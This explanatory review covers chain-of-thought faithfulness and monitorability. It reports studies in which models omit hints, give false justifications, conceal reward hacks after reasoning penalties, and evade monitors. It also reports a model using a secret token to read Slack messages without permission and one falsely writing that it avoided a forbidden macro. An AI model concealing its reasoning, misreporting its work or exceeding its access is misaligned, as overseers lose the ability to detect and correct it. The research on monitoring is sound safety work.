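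It is also hard to judge whether a chain mentions a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used gpt-oss-20b as the judge. Its labels matched theirs 80% of the time, but only 36% of the chains it flagged mentioned the hint, and it missed 69% of those that did. These figures are consistent with about 16 chains in 100 mentioning the hint and the judge flagging 14, only 5 of them correctly. The overall rate would then be nearly right even though most of the flags were wrong. In a separate study, Young found that the choice of classifier alone can change the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points.

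### Thinking text compared with answers

Since most users never see the raw chain, Young checked whether the answer mentions the same influences as the thinking text. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, each with six types of misleading hint. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong option that the hint had suggested. Young searched the thinking text and the answer separately for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked":

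| Where the keywords appeared | Responses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The thinking-only share varied widely between models. It was 19.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1, but 93.0% for gpt-oss-120b and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 answers contained a keyword.

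Where models mentioned the hint also depended on its type. When they followed the professor's hint, 58.8% of responses mentioned the professor in both the thinking and the answer. When the hint was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, 62.7% mentioned it only in the thinking. One question with this kind of hint asked what share of Americans consider uncensored media very important. In its thinking, gpt-oss-120b repeated the line about unauthorized access and concluded that it should answer B, but its answer gave only the letter. DeepSeek-R1 also chose B, but told the user that it was relying on the hint.

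The 55.4% is weaker evidence of widespread concealment than it seems, because in most of the cases from the models with the highest rates, the answer was a bare letter like this one, with no reasons given at all. That is still a problem for users, who can't tell a worked answer from a copied one, but anyone with access to the thinking text would have seen the hint there.

The 11.8% matters more for people who monitor the chain of thought itself, and it could be too high or too low. Young counted a response as influenced whenever it matched the hinted wrong option, but some of those responses would have been the same without the hint, so there was no influence to mention. A model may also refer to a hint in words that aren't on the keyword list. On the other hand, the list includes "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which often appear in reasoning that has nothing to do with a hint.

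### Why does the text leave something out?

One reason models leave a hint out of their written reasoning is that the hint is simple enough to use without writing about it. A model can read "the answer is A" and use it within a single forward pass. When METR asked models to immediately name the answer given by hints it had copied from Anthropic's setup, every model it tested could do so at least 99% of the time.

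Training may also discourage a model from mentioning what influenced it. Korbak and colleagues point out that when an ordinary model is prompted to reason step by step, its chain is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. In reasoning models, that pressure falls mainly on the answer. Young suggests that this produces the gap between thinking and answers, because a model can use a hint freely in its thinking but learns to leave it out of its answer. The study doesn't test this explanation. Some of gpt-oss-120b's thinking contains plans to leave things out, such as "I will not explicitly state 'D is false' in the final reasoning". Its stated purpose was to avoid confusion, so even this isn't clearly an attempt to deceive.

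The text can also give a false reason. One of Young's questions concerned urinary catheters in people with diabetes. DeepSeek-R1's thinking recognized that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B, but the hint pointed to D. Its answer then justified D by claiming that diabetes makes urine more dilute, so fewer minerals build up on the catheter. This mechanism appeared nowhere in the thinking, and a user could not tell that the model had chosen D for a different reason. False reasons can also occur in the chain of thought, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out a cosine backwards from a suggested result.

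Dense internal computation fully explains only the omissions where the hint was so easy to use that the model didn't need to write about it. It makes the other omissions possible, because a model can leave out or misreport a step only if it can complete that step without writing it down. But it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 wrote several sentences about dilute urine when "the hint says D" would have been shorter. To explain that, we would have to look at what training rewarded and at the human explanations the model learned to imitate.

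If models leave out hints because hints are easy to use without writing them down, they will also leave out harder material as they get better at reasoning without a chain of thought, even if developers never put any training pressure on the chain. If training causes the omissions, developers can prevent some of them by changing the training.

### Google's accidental penalty

A training accident at Google gives unusually direct evidence of what happens when training penalizes a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

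Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Over the course of training, the share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent.

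If the 26% is the increase in the number of hacks, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. In that case, the penalty roughly quadrupled the hacks the model didn't mention, from about 11 to 46, and only slightly reduced the ones it did, from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, but probably much more briefly, which would explain why the vocabulary declined so steeply.

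Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was removed from view, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although this is only one pair of small runs. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI had already reported in *CoT Monitoring* that strong training pressure on the chain of thought can teach models to hide their intent while they continue to hack.

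Only some kinds of pressure on the chain have this effect. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* distinguishes rewards that conflict with open reasoning from rewards that are aligned with it or have no bearing on it. In one experiment, a model had to track coin flips under a length penalty. The penalty conflicted with the writing the task required, and the model began using abbreviations that no longer had a clear meaning to readers. Rewards of the other two types left the reasoning transparent. Google's penalty seems to conflict with open reasoning, because hacking still earned a high score but writing about it lowered that score.

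### Is silence about a hint unfaithful?

Researchers often treat a chain of thought as an explanation of the model's answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought regarded it as a way to interpret the model. In their sample, 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems did so. They challenge this use of chain of thought, partly because of evidence that it is unfaithful to the model's actual reasoning.

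Zaman and Srivastava reply that much of this evidence shows only that chains are incomplete. A transformer's computation is spread over many layers and positions, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out. A chain could accurately report three considerations that mattered but omit a fourth, the professor's hint. It would then count as unfaithful under the hint test, even though everything in it was true.

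Zaman and Srivastava ran the hint test on three small Llama and Gemma models, then applied other tests to the chains that had failed. At least 80% of the switched answers came with a chain that didn't mention the hint, and for metadata and black-square hints, nearly all did. They then replaced each chain that omitted the hint with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so those chains had contributed to the answer.

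They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the chain. Let x be the question, h the hint, c the chain written without the hint and c′ the chain written with it. P is the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(x + h, c) − P(x, c)

indirect effect = P(x, c′) − P(x, c)

The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the old chain, and the indirect effect comes from giving the model the new chain without the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. The indirect effect tended to be larger than the direct effect for black squares and smaller for metadata. This agrees with Macar and colleagues' finding that hinted reasoning can steer a model that hasn't seen the hint.

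These results are good evidence that the chain influences the answer, but they don't show that it accurately reports what decided the answer. In the earlier example, where a manager's model recommends Ana, a cousin, the family tie might lead the model to list Ana's strengths first and skip over the weaker references, and that lopsided comparison might then change the decision. The text would be a cause of the recommendation and would still mislead the manager about why the model chose Ana.

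Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. They drew 128 chains for each question, kept those that switched to the hinted answer, and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. If c of n switched chains mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For Google's gemma-3-4b with the professor hint, the result was close to 90% at k = 16. The other two models stayed below 50%, and results for the metadata and black-square hints hardly improved with more attempts.

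This is weaker evidence than it seems, because faithful@k can never fall as k grows. If only 10 of 100 chains mention the hint, faithful@16 is 84%. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random lapses would produce similar growth for every type of hint, but faithful@k would stay flat either way for a hint that models almost never mention. A monitor also normally has only the one chain the model wrote, so it is little help that another chain might have mentioned the hint.

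They are right that leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the chain is false. Their distinction is most useful to someone who wants to know whether the written steps mattered, but it doesn't help a reader who needed to know about the hint.

### When the hint takes work to use

A chain of thought can leave things out and still be good enough for someone trying to catch bad behaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Monitoring Monitorability* that most practical purposes don't require faithfulness at all. METR tested this by making the hints harder.

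METR's researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult math problems whose answers are whole numbers, which a model was very unlikely to guess. They used only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser by email, and the model has to solve the brainteaser and add 4 to get the answer to the math problem. The researchers classed a clue as requiring a chain of thought if a model gave the clue's answer immediately no more than 1% of the time.

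They also relaxed the definition of faithfulness to accept a chain of thought that either contains every major step of the reasoning or acknowledges the clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This chain fails a strict test because the dream is made up, but it passes the relaxed one because it includes every major step.

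Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B often failed the strict test, even on complex clues. But in 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found only three in which a model plausibly failed the relaxed test. In those three, the model may instead have solved the problem properly. Prompts meant to make the models hide their reasoning didn't change the result for hard clues.

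METR then had OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the chain and the answer, but not the clue, and decide whether the model had solved the problem itself. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% when the clue was so easy that the model didn't need to write about it. The problems were beyond the models' abilities, so a right answer without a convincing solution looked suspicious whether or not the model mentioned a clue.

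In ordinary use, the detector would raise far more false alarms than correct ones. If one response in 1,000 relied on a clue, the detector would correctly flag 993 responses in a million and wrongly flag about 38,000, so about one flag in 40 would be right. METR acknowledges that the detector's error rates may be too high for some real uses.

The setup was also artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a prompt that pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made the models more likely to write about them. The runs with and without clues used different prompts and problems, and o3 may have detected the difference. METR expects simple behaviour to escape notice, such as taking an applicant's race into account when reviewing a CV. A model can do that in a single pass and may not write a failed proof that would reveal it.

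Which clues require written reasoning also depends on the model. METR sorted its clues by what three models from 2025 could do without writing, and GPT-6 Astra could probably handle some of the hard ones without writing. METR suggests making misbehaviour harder to carry out, so that models still need written reasoning to do it. For example, a model may be able to lie within one forward pass, but if investigators question two copies separately, both must come up with the same lie.

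## How much can a monitor still learn from the written reasoning?

METR's detector worked on one kind of behaviour, in a setting built for the purpose. To tell whether a new model is harder to monitor than the last one, developers need tests that cover many kinds of behaviour and produce comparable scores. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built such a suite for *Monitoring Monitorability*. It has 13 evaluations across 24 environments, according to OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

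### Scoring a monitor

In each test, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three kinds of test, which differ in how the experimenters know the right answer:

- **Intervention:** The experimenters change something, for example by adding a hint to the prompt, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the model's answer.
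- **Process:** The task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property:** The experimenters can check some property of the result directly, such as whether a program cheats to pass its tests. The monitor has to predict that property from the model's reasoning or actions.

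A monitor can miss bad behaviour or raise a false alarm. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the behaviour that it flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without the behaviour that it clears. The score, called g-mean² because it is the square of the two rates' geometric mean, multiplies them:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

If a monitor flags 90 of 100 programs that cheat and clears 80 of 100 that don't, its g-mean² is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. Counting correct verdicts would be misleading when cheating is rare. If 5 programs in 100 cheat, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time, but its g-mean² is zero.

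The score doesn't show some things that matter in practice. A monitor that catches 80% of cheats and clears 90% of honest programs also gets 0.72, although someone trying to prevent a disaster would prefer the one that catches 90%. The score also doesn't account for how common the behaviour is, so a monitor can score well even if most of its alarms are false, as they would be for METR's detector in ordinary use. And the score can be based on very few cases, since models that behave better in tests produce fewer examples to measure. In its 2026 tests, OpenAI reported outcome-property results whenever a model had shown the behaviour at least three times.

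### What the reasoning text adds

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final output. OpenAI concluded that most leading reasoning models of 2025 were fairly monitorable. However, monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

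Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, perhaps because a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to mention what decided its answer. Larger monitors also did better, as did monitors that reasoned more, and the extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the model's chain of thought.

To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation differed by a factor of up to about 100, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks. At settings where the models were equally capable, a small model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. This is what we would expect if larger models do more work per token. A developer could therefore make its product easier to monitor by running a smaller model for longer. Doing so would take more computation for each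 answer and slightly reduce capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". It might also make users wait longer, which the study didn't count. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

Another way to get more text is to ask the model a question after it has answered, such as whether the hint meaningfully influenced its choice. The model still has access to its earlier reasoning and writes a new chain of thought before replying. Monitors that read this new chain did better, especially when the original reasoning was short. They improved less when they saw only the reply, so the models apparently revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies.

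OpenAI also checked whether reinforcement learning was making its models harder to monitor. In two large training runs, monitorability rose during the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI warned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

### Does a harmful plan have to go through the text?

Test scores cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. The hope that monitors would also catch other dangerous behaviour rests largely on Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument, which has three premises:

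- Causing serious harm is a hard task.
- A model can't complete a hard task without written reasoning.
- The written reasoning reveals the harmful purpose.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that monitors only need to be able to read the reasoning that a dangerous task requires. The whole chain of thought doesn't have to be faithful. It can include reasoning that had no effect on the answer, and reasoning on harmless tasks can stay hidden.

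But some serious harm is easy to cause. In a simulation based on past coding tasks inside OpenAI, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. OpenAI reports that Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. OpenAI gave this its second-highest severity rating, though the action probably required little reasoning. A monitor could at least see the action, but it would have more trouble with harm that is easy to cause and looks innocent, such as a deliberately poor answer to a research question.

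A difficult project can also consist of many easy steps. An agent can run a command, read the result and choose the next command, so its interim results end up in files and tool output. A monitor would have to read the agent's actions as well as its chain of thought to see these results.

Any model of limited depth needs written reasoning for a task with a long enough chain of dependent steps, but which tasks are hard enough to need it varies from model to model. AISI put the no-CoT time horizon in mathematics at 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. A plan that takes a person ten minutes to work out would therefore probably appear in Sol's written reasoning, but may not appear in Astra's. Plans that require a lot of backtracking may be an exception, since Astra's horizons on number puzzles are much shorter. When evaluators told Astra to avoid detection, it succeeded more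 often than Sol, but apparently not on tasks that required long written reasoning.

Pachocki says chain-of-thought monitoring aims to monitor "exactly the capability increase from reasoning". It has never covered what a model can do without written reasoning. As models become more capable without it, written reasoning may still add as much capability as before. But harmful tasks don't get harder at the same rate, so models can do more and more of them without written reasoning.

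Even when a task requires written notes, the notes don't have to state a motive. Suppose an agent that buys parts for a company writes "A 14.20, B 13.90, B late twice, A discounts at 500, order 500 from A". It might write the same notes whether it wanted the best deal or favoured supplier A for some other reason, because the calculation depends on prices and delivery times and doesn't require a motive. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario, the sentences that stated a motive mattered least to the decision.

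In the roadmap, monitoring fails mainly because the model writes no reasoning or writes it in a coded form. The purchasing notes are a different kind of failure, because they are in plain English and leave out only the motive. Something similar happened when OpenAI gave models coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code restructuring. OpenAI doesn't consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment. A monitor that also knows the task and sees the finished code may still work out what happened, so the text can be useful even when the premise about purpose fails. But the monitor then has to judge the model's motives, and an innocent explanation will often fit the same notes.

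### Monitoring a model that reasons in vectors

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) bears on how much monitors would lose if the written reasoning disappeared altogether. It compares versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that answered immediately, wrote out their steps or reasoned in vectors. The versions that reasoned in vectors used CODI and SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI that also trains a decoder to turn each vector back into a written step.

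The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, a sentence in which the user suggested the correct answer. The monitor saw only the version with the hint and had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The hints were correct because a model would rarely give a particular wrong answer on its own, so the monitor could detect the effect of a wrong hint just by checking whether the answer matched it. Some of the models hardly used the hints at first, so the researchers fine-tuned all of them to use hints.

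They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case where the hint changed the answer than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1. These are some of the averages:

| What the monitor read | School mathematics | Everyday questions | Everyday questions from another source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasoning and answer, no special training | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
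| Written reasoning and answer, trained monitor | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CODI's answer only, trained monitor | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI's vectors converted to tokens, trained monitor | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Activations at the answer, written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Activations at the answer, CODI | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

In mathematics, the written reasoning helped the monitor because the model often worked out one number and then answered with another. The answer contradicted the last written step in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, compared with 4% of the others. Everyday questions leave more room for argument, so the model could write a plausible case for the hinted answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in those cases with reasoning about a different, randomly chosen question, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82, because the text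 no longer fit the answer.

In mathematics, converting CODI's vectors to tokens recovered most of what the monitor had lost. SIM-CoT's decoder, which was built for this purpose, didn't help. On everyday questions, the decoder produced almost the same phrase about "people" for every vector. The results depended more on the type of task and on access to activations than on whether the model reasoned in words.

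These results don't show that developers could give up written reasoning without losing much of their ability to monitor models. The probes were trained on many labelled examples of the exact behaviour they had to detect, while an ordinary language model scored 0.88 with no examples by reading the written mathematics. Needing no examples is a big advantage when a developer doesn't know what misbehaviour to look for. The trained monitors for the latent models also lost much of their accuracy on everyday questions from another source, and the probe for SIM-CoT fell almost to chance, at 0.53. Using a hint is also a very simple behaviour to detect, and the model was tiny. Ferreira and colleagues don't know whether the signal would survive reinforcement learning.

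### Visible reasoning as a stand-in

Researchers outside the leading companies usually can't read raw chains of thought, and even summaries may be missing. When AISI tested Astra through OpenAI's developer interface, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. Researchers can work around this by asking the model to reason step by step in its visible answer and studying that text instead.

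*The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* tested this substitute on six open and proprietary reasoning models. Hidden and visible reasoning differed consistently in how much they contained features such as self-talk, checking, backtracking and statements about the argument's structure. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell the two apart more than 90% of the time. The differences were larger on harder questions and when the reasoning changed the final answer, the cases where monitoring should be most useful.

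When the models knew that a monitor was reading, their use of hints was also much harder to detect in their visible reasoning than in their hidden reasoning. A likely reason is that developers grade the visible output during training and mostly leave the hidden reasoning ungraded. Studies of visible reasoning may therefore make a model look harder to monitor than it is for its developer. But they may be realistic for a company that buys access to the model and sees only the output.

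### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists lower monitorability among the most important things to know about the launch. The system card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 2025 test suite and a few newer tests, using Sol as the monitor for both models.

When the monitor read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths, although the gap narrowed for longer chains. Astra also scored lower at most lengths when the monitor saw everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in practice. It scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and final outputs, but this is only partly good news. In two of the five tests with especially large gains, Astra's final answers did acknowledge outside influences more often. OpenAI attributes the gains in the other three to flaws in the monitoring or the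 tests, or to Astra's clumsier attempts at concealment.

OpenAI traces most of the decline to shorter reasoning. At the same effort setting, Astra writes much less than Sol and more often writes nothing or almost nothing before it acts. The missing text often included the evidence the monitor needed. In three tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length. But Astra probably needs a higher effort setting to write as much as Sol, so these comparisons don't describe what users get by default.

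In two other tests, Astra was harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. One used health questions with a patient's opinion added to the prompt. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. Young had found the opposite pattern, in which models mentioned a hint in their thinking but left it out of the answer.

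OpenAI thinks Astra writes less because it has less need to put its reasoning into words and is also less inclined to. Its growing ability to work without a chain of thought explains the reduced need but not the reduced inclination, since Astra could still write down reasoning when it doesn't have to. OpenAI is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, so an accidental penalty like Google's is an unlikely explanation.

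OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its own chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase. The company is "quite confident" that design changes don't explain the increase in controllability. It found that controllability rose together with no-CoT capability. But the statement doesn't rule out that Astra's reported recurrent depth contributed to no-CoT capability itself, and through it to the shorter chains.

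AISI found that the reasoning Astra does write is also more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear. AISI's testers could generally follow the text, and they expect some of the odd phrases would make sense with more context. They also have preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible later in tasks with many steps. Using Sol as the monitor may have widened the measured gap a little, since Sol may read its own style more easily than Astra's.

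OpenAI released Astra anyway because it considers the model better aligned. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes models that may be getting safer while they get harder to monitor. These two trends are hard to separate because a monitor flags fewer responses both when a model behaves better and when it reveals less. Serious misbehaviour in coding tasks usually involves visible actions, such as deleting data, so the drop in flagged responses probably reflects at least some improvement in behaviour. It would be much weaker evidence about behaviour that looks innocent from the outside.

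OpenAI also checked whether Astra behaved better only because it suspected a test. It excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned such a suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this check relies on the models writing their suspicions down, which they seem to be doing less.

### How far can developers rely on it?

Industry opinion had been cautiously positive. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, called it lucky that models reason in readable language and listed four threats: drift away from ordinary English, direct training pressure on the reasoning, indirect training pressure, and a move to latent reasoning. The list did not include rising no-CoT capability in a model that still writes ordinary text, although this now appears to be a main cause of Astra's decline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called monitoring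 valuable but fragile in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It urged developers to publish monitorability scores and, other things being equal, not to train chains of thought to look nice.

By September, Pachocki was writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Pachocki still regards the method as critical for studying models like Astra and thinks the problems may be solvable, for instance by better understanding how training objectives interact. But Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress, and argues that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI says it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new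 situations, but the system card doesn't specify the limit.

Outside critics are more pessimistic. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* gives very high odds that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will no longer do the job developers now use it for. One model generation is little to extrapolate from, but OpenAI itself gives a similar warning, that comparable declines in future generations would probably soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, sees a threat to accountability and argues that developers must not give up the ability to scrutinize their models in exchange for capability.

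AISI's evidence covers more than one company. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. Taylor's own view at the time was that oversight was "pretty decent", since monitors could usually catch models that deliberately did something bad, but Taylor suspected that the problem was still in an easy phase. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. According to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网), AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

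How much monitorability developers can recover depends largely on why models write less. If Astra's short chains are mostly a habit, developers should be able to recover most of the lost monitorability by getting more text through higher effort settings, smaller models or follow-up questions. If Astra has usually settled on an answer before it writes anything, asking for more text may only produce performative reasoning like DeepSeek-R1's on easy questions.

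## Can the internal reasoning be read, or the written reasoning kept informative?

A developer who can't learn enough by asking a model for more text could look for the missing information in its activations, or train it to write text that reveals more about what it does.

### Probes as monitors

When a model gives the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, its text may not show whether it followed the hint or would have chosen that answer anyway. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to tell the two apart. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint and kept only the chains of thought that didn't mention it. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, or a tag in the question's formatting.

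Probes trained on activations from the end of the chain did better than GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the question, the hint, the chain and the answer. The lead was large for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and smaller for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes that used activations from before the reasoning model wrote anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text. When these early probes also had to rule out cases where the reasoning model would ignore the hint, their AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82 (guessing gives 0.5).

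The hint was much easier to detect at some points in the chain than at others. On one set of questions, a probe of Qwen3-8B could identify the option an expert had suggested with 99% accuracy at the start of the chain, little better than chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. The model can retrieve the hint through attention at any point, so its activations don't have to encode it throughout. A monitor that sampled only the middle of the chain would miss the hint.

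The comparison gave the probes an advantage, because they had learned from thousands of labelled examples while GPT-5-nano had only instructions. Mirtaheri and Belkin also leave open which features their probes rely on. When a model would have chosen the hinted option anyway, it presumably considers that option correct, so a probe could succeed by detecting that judgment rather than the hint's influence.

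Probes also did well at predicting whether a model would comply with a harmful request. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied open reasoning models that tend to comply because their reasoning training had weakened their earlier safety training. The chains often contain both a warning that the request is illegal and a plan for fulfilling it, so they are hard to interpret. The researchers scored each method by how well it identified the safe answers:

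F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of answers predicted to be safe that were safe, and recall is the share of safe answers that the method found. On three sets of requests to one 7-billion-parameter model, a simple probe scored 69 to 74 out of 100, while GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text, scored 51 to 55. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict whether the model's answer would be safe, up to 50 sentences before the model gave it.

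Seven computer science students who read the chains also did worse than the probe. Those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up on irrelevant cues such as length. On two other models, however, a text classifier that checked each paragraph for harmful content matched or beat the probe on a measure that, unlike F1, doesn't depend on the choice of cutoff.

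A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and it may fail when the setting changes, as one of Ferreira and colleagues' probes did. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) cites evidence that probes lose accuracy on new kinds of data, and warns that probes for unfaithful reasoning may do the same.

### Turning activations into descriptions

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in ordinary English without needing a question in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe several that they built at Anthropic for Claude models. Each consists of two language models that start as copies of the model being studied.

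The verbalizer receives a single activation, h, from a layer about two thirds of the way up. The software puts this vector into the verbalizer's prompt in the place where the vector for a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a description, z. The reconstructor then sees only the description and has to rebuild the original activation:

error = |h − reconstructor(z)|²

Both models learn from this number. The reconstructor learns by regression, with the true activation as its target. The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is a series of sampled words, so it uses reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours the ones that lead to the smallest error.

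Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, since it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained it on summaries of the text that had produced each activation. A penalty for straying too far from its starting point helps to keep the later descriptions readable. They measure success as the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − average error / average squared distance from the mean activation

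Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The models scored 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

### What a good reconstruction proves

The reconstructor's only input is the description, so a good reconstruction shows that the description carries a lot of information about the activation. The words may still not mean what they appear to mean, because the two models could in principle develop a private code, such as one that stores information in the order of the bullet points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

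The descriptions also contain invented details. One correctly identified a text's subject as Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. False claims were common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. Deleting a false claim usually hurt reconstruction less than deleting a true one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no equivalent way to check claims about the model's intentions.

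The 20 to 40% of variance that the descriptions miss could also matter, because a small difference in the numbers could separate a plan to cheat from a plan to work honestly. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might draw a conclusion that the original model never reached.

The researchers returned to the carrot couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6, to test whether the model uses the information in a description. The description at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude ended the couplet with the new rhyme. This is good evidence that the description had captured part of the plan, though some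 of the new lines were clumsy.

An arithmetic example bears more directly on unwritten reasoning. Claude had to use a tool to work out a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without writing out a calculation or mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 and was relying on that result. Circuit tracing supported this, because features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude was still reading the problem.

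Other cases are more worrying but harder to confirm. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, used a macro in a task despite instructions not to, then added a line to its script saying it hadn't. The descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, but Claude's output didn't. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and never wrote that it suspected a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

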